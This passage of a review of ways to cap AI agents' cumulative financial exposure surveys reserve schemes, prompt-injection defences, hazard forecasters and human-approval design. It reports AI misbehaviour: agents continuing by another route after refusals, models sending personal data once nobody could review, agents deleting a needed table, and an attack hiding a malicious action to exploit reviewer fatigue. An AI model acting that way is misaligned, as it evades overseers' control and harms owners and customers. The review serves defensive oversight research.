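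This protection can require large reserves. In the earlier example, 100 actions each had a 1% chance of losing one unit. Since 1% is far more than 0.05%, each action needs a reserve of a full unit, for a total of 100. An owner who knew the failures were independent could cover the total loss 95% of the time with 3 units. The extra reserve is smaller when partial losses are common. For the purchases in the irreversibility budget's simulation, the same division over 100 orders would raise the charge from 52% of the price to about 79%.

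The owner also has to choose the number of actions in advance, which is often hard. Giving each action a smaller share than the last would avoid this, but later actions would then need larger reserves than identical earlier ones.

### What the guarantee assumes

The union bound holds no matter how failures are related, but each reserve still has to be large enough. If a supplier stops accepting returns and the software keeps using its old estimates, every reserve can fall short at once. The irreversibility budget failed in the same way when a price alert reduced recoveries.

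Chen's software estimates each action's extra loss and adds a margin based on how far off earlier estimates were, a method called conformal prediction. A margin that is too small only 0.05% of the time requires at least 1,999 comparable past cases, and ordinary conformal prediction also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Chen had not yet tested whether the reserves cover losses as often as intended.

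Actions that are their own substitutes cause a different problem. The scheme counts only the extra loss an action causes compared with its substitute, so a small payment that is its own substitute counts as zero loss. In one of Chen's stress tests, with a budget of 500, the software refused a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675, but allowed, with no reserve, ten $50 coupons worth the same total.

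Chen's solution adds up the payments to one customer over a period. If they total E dollars, the required reserve is 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero when E is below 50. Ten coupons then require a reserve of $675, the same as the single refund. If the software checked the coupons one at a time, it would still approve seven before the budget ran out, so it has to calculate the reserve for the whole batch before paying any of it.

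This tracks accumulated risk for each customer but not across customers. An agent that wrongly sent a $50 coupon to each of 1,000 customers would give away $50,000, yet the formula would not require a reserve for any of the coupons. To catch that mistake, the owner would need a total covering all customers.

### How much reserve different jobs need

Chen measured the share of the agents' proposed work that the software released at different budgets, in most cases giving more weight to riskier actions. The table shows the budget at which the software released half of the work.

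| Setting | Material tested | Reserve needed to release half |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 public τ-bench records | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 public τ-bench records | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 |

Chen attributes the 22-fold spread to how hard the worst actions in each setting are to undo. That fits the order of the results, but the database figure depends heavily on the reserve for one action, deleting a table, which required about 6,400 units. Budgets up to 5,500 allowed no action that needed a reserve, while at 6,500 the agents deleted the table in 53% of runs. So the budget behaved much like a limit on single actions. The paper is also inconsistent about this figure, which one passage places above 8,000, the largest budget tested.

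The airline results are hard to reconcile with Chen's argument that no budget can put a number on a commitment to an outside party. Bookings are such commitments, and the software began allowing them once the budget rose from 500 to 750.

Chen also tested three models on a live Postgres database. In one task, they had to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and deleting it cost $1,350. In the other, they had to clear out old rows, and a mistaken deletion cost $700. With a budget of 500, none of the 30 runs caused a loss. But the harmful actions needed reserves of more than 5,000, so any software that correctly enforced the limit would have blocked them. After the first refusal, the models made an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals that needed a reserve.

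With a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini deleted the needed table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. The live test shows that the software can refuse an expensive action. Neither the live test nor the four comparisons involved many agents reacting to one event, which is where a guarantee that doesn't need independence would be most useful.

### Totals from the request and from past runs

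Du and colleagues, at Perplexity and Purdue University, designed RATION mainly to resist prompt injection. Before a task begins, a language model turns any limits in the user's request into rules that apply to single actions or to the whole task.

To compare the task with earlier ones, the software also groups past requests by purpose and records which tools agents used in ordinary runs of each kind. It sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone outside, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model processes). Each threshold is the 95th percentile, which about 5% of past runs exceeded. If new tasks resemble old ones, up to 15% of ordinary runs could cross at least one of the three thresholds.

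RATION blocks any action that would break a limit set in the request. When an action would cross a threshold based on past runs, RATION only holds it and asks the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half, so an agent that insists can continue. A threshold of 10 calls becomes 15 after one intervention and about 76 after five. Du and colleagues chose this response for tests without a human user, and suggest asking the user in interactive settings.

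They tested RATION on four sets of tasks containing planted attacks.

| Test | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with RATION | Tasks completed under attack, without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7%, 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1%, 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2%, 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5%, 59.0% |

These are strong results, but much of the improvement came from rules about single actions. On AgentDyn, single-action rules based on the user's request cut attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding controls on totals, also based on the request, reduced it to 9.1%. A list of usual tools then lowered it to 5.9%, and thresholds from past runs lowered it to 1.4%. The two cumulative controls, the totals and the thresholds, account for about a third of the improvement. On DTap's telecom tasks, they account for only 2.5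 points of a 36-point fall, and the thresholds contributed nothing. Adding the controls in a different order might change these shares.

RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, the web page that an agent needed was missing. Undefended agents often tried other addresses, well beyond what the user had asked for, and behaved unsafely in 10 of 12 runs, while agents with RATION never did. Any one extra request may be reasonable, so the number of requests is a useful warning sign here.

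Counts are a weak measure of stakes, though. A $10 refund and a $10,000 refund each add one to the number of calls, and the larger one may not use any more tokens. RATION's thresholds are percentiles of past behaviour, and the usual amount of activity may already expose the owner to more than they can afford to lose. If past runs typically involved twenty-five purchases, the thresholds would let the shop's agent place all twenty orders, although exposure passes the owner's tolerance at the seventh.

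A dollar limit would solve this for one task, but only if the user states it, because RATION does not set limits itself. Its totals also reset with each task, so fifty purchasing agents could each stay within their own limits while together exceeding the company's.

### Forecasting a hazard

Some monitors use an agent's history to predict hazards. DreamGuard, from Lin and colleagues, uses a small neural network that keeps a compact summary of the run so far. Before each action, it predicts how the action would change that summary and produces two scores between 0 and 1. One estimates whether the action is immediately hazardous, and the other estimates whether the run is approaching a hazard.

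To train the second score, the researchers labelled the first hazardous step as 1 and gave the steps just before it values that decreased the further they were from it. The software averages this score over recent steps and over a longer period, then combines both averages with the immediate-hazard score. A high value for any of the three can be enough to stop the agent.

The researchers trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which danger builds up over several steps. On other runs from the same set, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones, intervening an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazard, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. Every monitor's detection and false-alarm rates in this test are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test included only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught 74–77% of unsafe runs. Its false-alarm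 rate was 29.4% on AgentDojo, so an owner would probably need to recalibrate it for new work. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

The average score is a poor substitute for a running total. If an agent takes 100 actions that each score 0.02, the average is still 0.02. But if each score were the true chance of an independent failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 87%. The network might learn to raise its scores as similar actions accumulate, but only if its training data included harm caused by many actions together.

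*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates an agent's chance of staying safe from its current situation onward. The monitor represents each situation as a list of yes-or-no facts, which for a household robot might include whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one situation led to another in earlier runs, then calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe one. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes, for example by warning the agent that leaving the kitchen now would be risky.

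In tests with simulated household agents, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agents instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks than with warnings. In a driving simulator, the monitor gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation at a setting with no false alarms, although in some scenarios the warning was well under a second. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each driving scenario, too few for the formal accuracy guarantee their method can provide.

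This model uses only the current list of facts, so earlier actions matter only if the list reflects them. An owner could add the exposure so far to the list and define any total above $2,000 as unsafe. The monitor could then warn that the agent was likely to reach its limit, which might help the owner avoid stopping a job halfway through. But the software would still need charges and a running total to know the exposure.

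A forecast of one hazard also leaves out the size of the loss. A 1% chance of a bad order is the same whether the order would lose $300 or $30,000. If fifty agents each have a 1% chance of failure, their separate forecasts do not show whether the agents are likely to fail one at a time or all together.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) takes a simpler approach, checking an agent's history for seven known attack patterns, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it out. This can catch steps that look harmless individually but are dangerous in combination. But when it finds a pattern, it uses the highest of the available risk levels instead of adding them, so twenty medium-risk orders that match no pattern remain medium-risk.

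### Limiting average cost during training

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to build a limit into the agent's behaviour. Developers give each step a reward and a separate cost, then train the model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost below a limit d:

average of (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) ≤ d,

where c₁ is the cost of the first step and T is the number of steps. Many versions give later costs less weight. A common method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, raising the penalty when the average is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

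*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) adapted this idea to neural networks and tested it on simulated robots. The method changes the policy, the rule the model uses to choose its actions, in small steps. Each step is the change predicted to improve reward most while keeping the average cost within the limit. If no small change would satisfy the limit, the method reduces the cost first.

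Because the cost covers the whole run, a model can learn that a low-cost step now will lead to high-cost steps later, which it would not learn from a per-action gate. But the limit applies to the average cost over many runs, and correlation between actions does not change that average. In the stock-ordering example, each order has a 1-in-20 chance of losing $300, so its average loss is $15. A limit of $2,000 on the average weekly loss would allow 133 orders. If all of them came from one spreadsheet with a 1-in-20 chance of being wrong, the shop would lose $39,900 in one week out of twenty.

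A lower limit does restrict large losses somewhat. If a share q of weeks have losses of $2,000 or more, those weeks alone add at least $2,000 × q to the average weekly loss. An owner who doesn't know how the failures are related could guarantee that such weeks make up no more than 1% of the total only by keeping the average to $20, which would allow one order a week.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies the same kind of limit to systems already in operation. It defines risk as expected harm, estimates how much comes from a system's data, hardware and models, and compares the sum with a total allowance. Because the sum covers parts of the system rather than actions, it would not show how much of the allowance each new order used. It also has the same weakness of not distinguishing a rare disaster from frequent small losses when both have the same average.

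Training can target the worst outcomes more directly. Chen notes that researchers have put expected shortfall into training objectives. But the model can learn only from disasters that occur in training. If a supplier refuses returns in one run out of 1,000, the model learns nothing about that event from most runs. If the simulator leaves the event out, the model can't learn about it at all.

The limit also applies to only one policy at a time. If a company deploys fifty copies of a model that each meet the limit, one price alert could still lead them all to spend at once, and nothing in their training tracks their combined spending. If the owner's risk tolerance changes, a model trained to a fixed limit may need retraining, while lowering an exposure budget means changing one number. Training can make an agent less likely to reach a limit on total exposure, but the owner still needs software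 to enforce that limit.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it adds up | What shares the total | How it handles correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility budget | A cautious charge for each action's residual loss | Every agent using the account | Allows for losses that rise and fall together, but not for a shared event that makes recovery worse |
| Actuarial interface | Reserves for extra loss compared with a safe substitute | Actions and agents that the owner groups together | Works for any correlation if each reserve is adequate |
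| RATION | Quantities limited by the user, plus calls and tokens | One agent's current task | Does not measure it |
| DreamGuard | No total; it averages hazard scores | One agent's run | Reflects links between steps that it has learned, but not links between agents |
| ProbGuard | No total; it forecasts the chance of staying safe | One agent's run | Reflects only what is in its list of facts |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average cost over a run | Runs of one policy | Limits the average, which correlation does not change |

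## What a reviewer needs to see, and when to ask

Software can keep a running total, but a person still has to choose the limit and respond when an agent asks to exceed it. That person usually receives a request about one action. According to AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a request should describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. A reviewer could work out the total from the history, but few would do so for every request.

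### A request that shows the total

To judge total exposure, a reviewer needs to know the open exposure, the tolerance, which open actions could fail together, how much the new action adds, and how much would be lost if the assumption those actions share is wrong.

The example request below uses invented numbers. The company will tolerate a loss of up to $20,000 across all its open orders. Its supplier refunds 70% of the price of a mistaken order, but takes back at most $20,000 of goods a month.

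| Line in the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Order $10,000 of pump seals |
| Loss if only this order is a mistake | $3,000 |
| Open exposure, at normal refunds | $15,000 now, $18,000 with this order (tolerance $20,000) |
| Largest group that could fail together | 11 open orders, worth $30,000, based on the June sales forecast; this would be the twelfth |
| Loss if the forecast is wrong | $16,000 now, $26,000 with this order |
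| Last check of the forecast | None recorded |
| Choices | Refuse, reduce the order, wait for someone to check the forecast, or approve a recorded exception |

If the forecast is wrong, the company can return $20,000 of the $30,000 in goods it has already ordered. It gets $14,000 back and loses $16,000. The new order would add its full $10,000 to that loss, because returning the earlier goods would use up the supplier's monthly limit on returns.

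A conventional prompt would cover only the pump seals. The order would also pass a simple check of the running total, since $18,000 is below the tolerance. Only the potential loss from a wrong forecast exceeds the tolerance, so the reviewer can see that the forecast is what to check. Checking it once would settle the main doubt about all twelve orders.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the layout of a request matters. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

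| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

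More information clearly helped people notice broken instructions, but the benefit of arranging it is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The fullest screen took twice as long to read as the short description, so it suits a few important requests better than hundreds of routine ones. The study didn't test judging a financial total, which may be easier or harder.

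The fourth screen let the reviewer open the events behind each statement and showed where evidence was missing. An exposure request should likewise link the $26,000 to the twelve orders and the supplier's terms, and list any open orders whose sources the software could not trace.

A tidy summary can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display of an agent's steps raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. This may be because the display put prominent green ticks beside requirements it had wrongly marked as met. A green tick beside "$18,000 of $20,000" could similarly mislead a reviewer.

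The reviewer also needs to know which other actions a refusal covers. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits those refusals had set. If a reviewer refuses the pump seals because of the forecast, the software should hold every later order that uses the forecast, including orders to other suppliers.

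### Plans and single prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. A plan describes an approach the user probably has opinions about, and it arrives before the work starts, when changes are easy to make. Plans are also much rarer than permission requests.

But the two rates don't prove it, because perfectly careful users would produce the same figures if 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a small change, and people who ask for plans may already be more careful. The evidence of inattention is better for single commands, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones, but that experiment did not include faulty plans.

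People sometimes miss faults in plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, found that some participants failed to notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task's requirements. The paper warns that people can trust a plan too much because it seems plausible.

Approving a plan helps limit cumulative exposure even if people read it no more carefully than they read single requests, because a plan can state the total in advance. A reviewer who sees "Place twelve orders totaling $40,000, all based on the June forecast" can question the forecast before the company spends anything. The approval should cover only what the plan states, so the software should request approval again if the total, the supplier or the source changes.

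Long jobs also need checks along the way. Stopping at every step wastes the user's time, but checking only at the end may mean redoing everything after an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model to place checks where they would minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred it.

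That model measures time and assumes that the user can correct a mistake by redoing the work. An agent's owner could measure residual loss instead, which would move the checks earlier. The best time to ask about the June forecast is before the first order that relies on it, or after one small order has tested it.

Many rules for when to ask still apply to one action at a time. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as a payment above a preset amount. An agent can make any number of smaller payments without reaching that checkpoint. An owner could add a checkpoint that depends on the total, such as when open exposure, or the loss from one shared cause, first passes half the tolerance.

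Experienced users may rely less on approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is editing a draft but badly when it is placing orders, because by the time the user notices a pattern, the company may already be committed to most of the orders.

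### Reviewers who tire and disagree

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan asks how many actions an approval system should refer to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult, as ones to allow, send for approval or block. A language model then scored the risk of the actions that fixed rules could not settle.

To measure disagreement, Turan had a language model label the same actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Because a model played all three roles, the agreement score is at best a rough guide to how much human reviewers would disagree.

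The study also simulates fatigue. The imaginary reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C requests. After ℓ requests, where ℓ is more than C, the chance of catching one is

1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), but never less than 0.2.

With C = 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions falls to a half by the 50th request and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

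| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The software will miss dangerous actions if it sends too few to the reviewer, but sending too many tires the reviewer out. An attacker can exploit that fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With C = 25 and 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When it sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

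As Turan acknowledges, the pattern follows from the assumed formula. That formula has no term for rest and assumes the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The study makes a good case that an owner should treat attention as limited, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how many requests a real person can handle.

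A running total could reduce the disagreement as well as the number of requests. Reasonable people differ about whether a $10,000 order is "risky", but they can agree that $26,000 is more than $20,000. They may still disagree about the tolerance or the estimated loss, but the owner can settle those once, in advance.

### When the budget runs out

When an account is full, an agent can wait for open orders to settle or ask for more room. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software records each exception separately from the ordinary budget, so an auditor can tell risk that somebody chose to accept from risk that the software failed to stop.

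In the purchasing simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions in a budget period restored 93% of the work that came after the price alert and added $75,000 of recorded exposure. Even if the company lost all $75,000 on top of its usual losses under the budget, its average loss would stay below its tolerance.

The limit of 50 probably had little effect on this result. Orders averaged about $16,000, so $75,000 represents roughly 9 orders if it counts the charges, or 19 if it counts the average losses. The simulation involved no human reviewers, so it shows that fairly few exceptions can keep ordinary work going, but not that a person would choose the right ones.

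One objection is that people will approve requests for more budget as automatically as they approve permission prompts. Credit Suisse doubled its limit for Archegos after the fund had exceeded it, which suggests that even well-paid specialists can approve increases this way. There are three common replies.

With a budget, the software requests a decision only when the budget is nearly used up, so the reviewer gets fewer requests and should have more time for each one. But a shared trigger can use up the budget suddenly. In the simulation, the budget blocked more than 100 of the orders that the alert prompted. If each blocked order produced a request, the reviewer would face the same flood as before. The software should combine these requests into one question about the alert.

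Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one at a time, while another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

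The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Yet when prompted about an action that went too far, people with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. The people with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had put off most of the decisions. Because the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, the result doesn't show that fewer prompts caused the higher approval rate. Still, an owner should not assume that fewer prompts make people more careful.

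**Rate limits.** A cap on exceptions limits the damage even if the reviewer approves everything. It works best as an amount of money, because 50 exceptions could be small orders or large ones. If the ordinary budget is $20,000 and the reviewer can add $5,000 a month, the owner should be prepared to lose $25,000.

**Separate records** do not prevent a bad approval, but they let the owner see a reviewer's habits. If a reviewer grants 97% of requests for more budget, the owner can see that the stated limit is no longer the real one. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. An owner could also occasionally insert a test request that the reviewer should refuse.

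The rate limit seems the strongest of the three because it does not depend on anyone's attention. It also helps if the software treats an unanswered request as a refusal. AWS recommends sending such requests to a second reviewer or using a safe default. When the budget is full, the safe default is usually not to act.

### Leaving the total to the agent

If reviewers tire, an owner might prefer to tell the agent its limit and trust it to stop. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models adjust to risk. They took 157 records of agents at work, stopped each one at a risky decision and asked the model for its next thought and action. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time, producing 1,249 test cases.

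The two features that matter most here are scale, the number of people or things the action affects directly, and oversight, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect. When the model could not carry out the request safely, the rate of unsafe actions averaged 60% if the researchers had changed oversight and 57% if they had changed scale, compared with 38% if they had changed how harmful the action itself was.

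Removing review also changed what models did. Of 86 cases that a model had handled safely in the original version, 45 were handled unsafely once nobody could review the action. In one example, models at first didn't send customers' personal data to an outsider, but did so once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and was no longer available. An agent working overnight on an approved budget is in a similar position.

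The evidence on scale is weaker. Only 14 of 78 safe cases became unsafe when the action affected more people or things, so much of the 57% probably reflects cases that were already difficult. The test also enlarged a single action rather than adding many small ones, and it covered only the next decision. A panel of language models assigned the safety labels, and in a validation test, labels from a larger panel matched human judgements 79% of the time. AURA-Eval therefore gives reason to doubt that agents will be careful when nobody is checking, but it did not test whether they can keep track of a total.

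Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *BAGEN*. At each step of a recorded task, they asked five models how much more of a budget the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. The budgets covered computing and, in a simulated warehouse, money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually identified the problem only in the last fifth of the run.

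Newer models may estimate better, and even these forecasts had some use. Stopping runs that the model classified as impossible saved 28–64% of the computing in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But for warehouse spending, a straight-line projection from the spending so far was often about as accurate as the model's forecast. An agent can usefully warn its owner that a job may need more budget, but ordinary software should add up what the agent has already put at risk, and that software can also refuse the next action.

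### Who sets the tolerance, and over what period

Someone who will have to answer for the loss should set the tolerance. IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do and should decide in advance who is responsible for what. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on filling shelves is a poor choice, because the manager gains from extra orders while the company bears the losses. When customers' data is at risk, the tolerance should not rest only on the owner's willingness to take risks, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

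Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that a business can't set its budget, meaning how many charges to allow, directly from the loss it will tolerate. Because they set charges cautiously, a full account usually leads to a loss well below the tolerance. That may tempt an owner to double the budget, which in the simulation made breaches of the tolerance much more common.

The owner also has to choose the period each limit covers, and any single period misses something. Suppose a shop limits its agent to $2,000 of new exposure a day, and the agent adds $1,500 every working day. After four weeks it has put $30,000 at risk without reaching the daily limit. A monthly limit of $20,000 would stop it on the fourteenth day. But with only the monthly limit, a faulty price alert could lead the agent to put all $20,000 at risk in the first hour of the month.

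Using both limits catches sudden bursts and slow build-ups. The daily limit should cover the previous 24 hours instead of resetting at midnight, or the agent could add $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

The owner still needs a limit on open exposure as well, because a mistake can take longer than either period to come to light.
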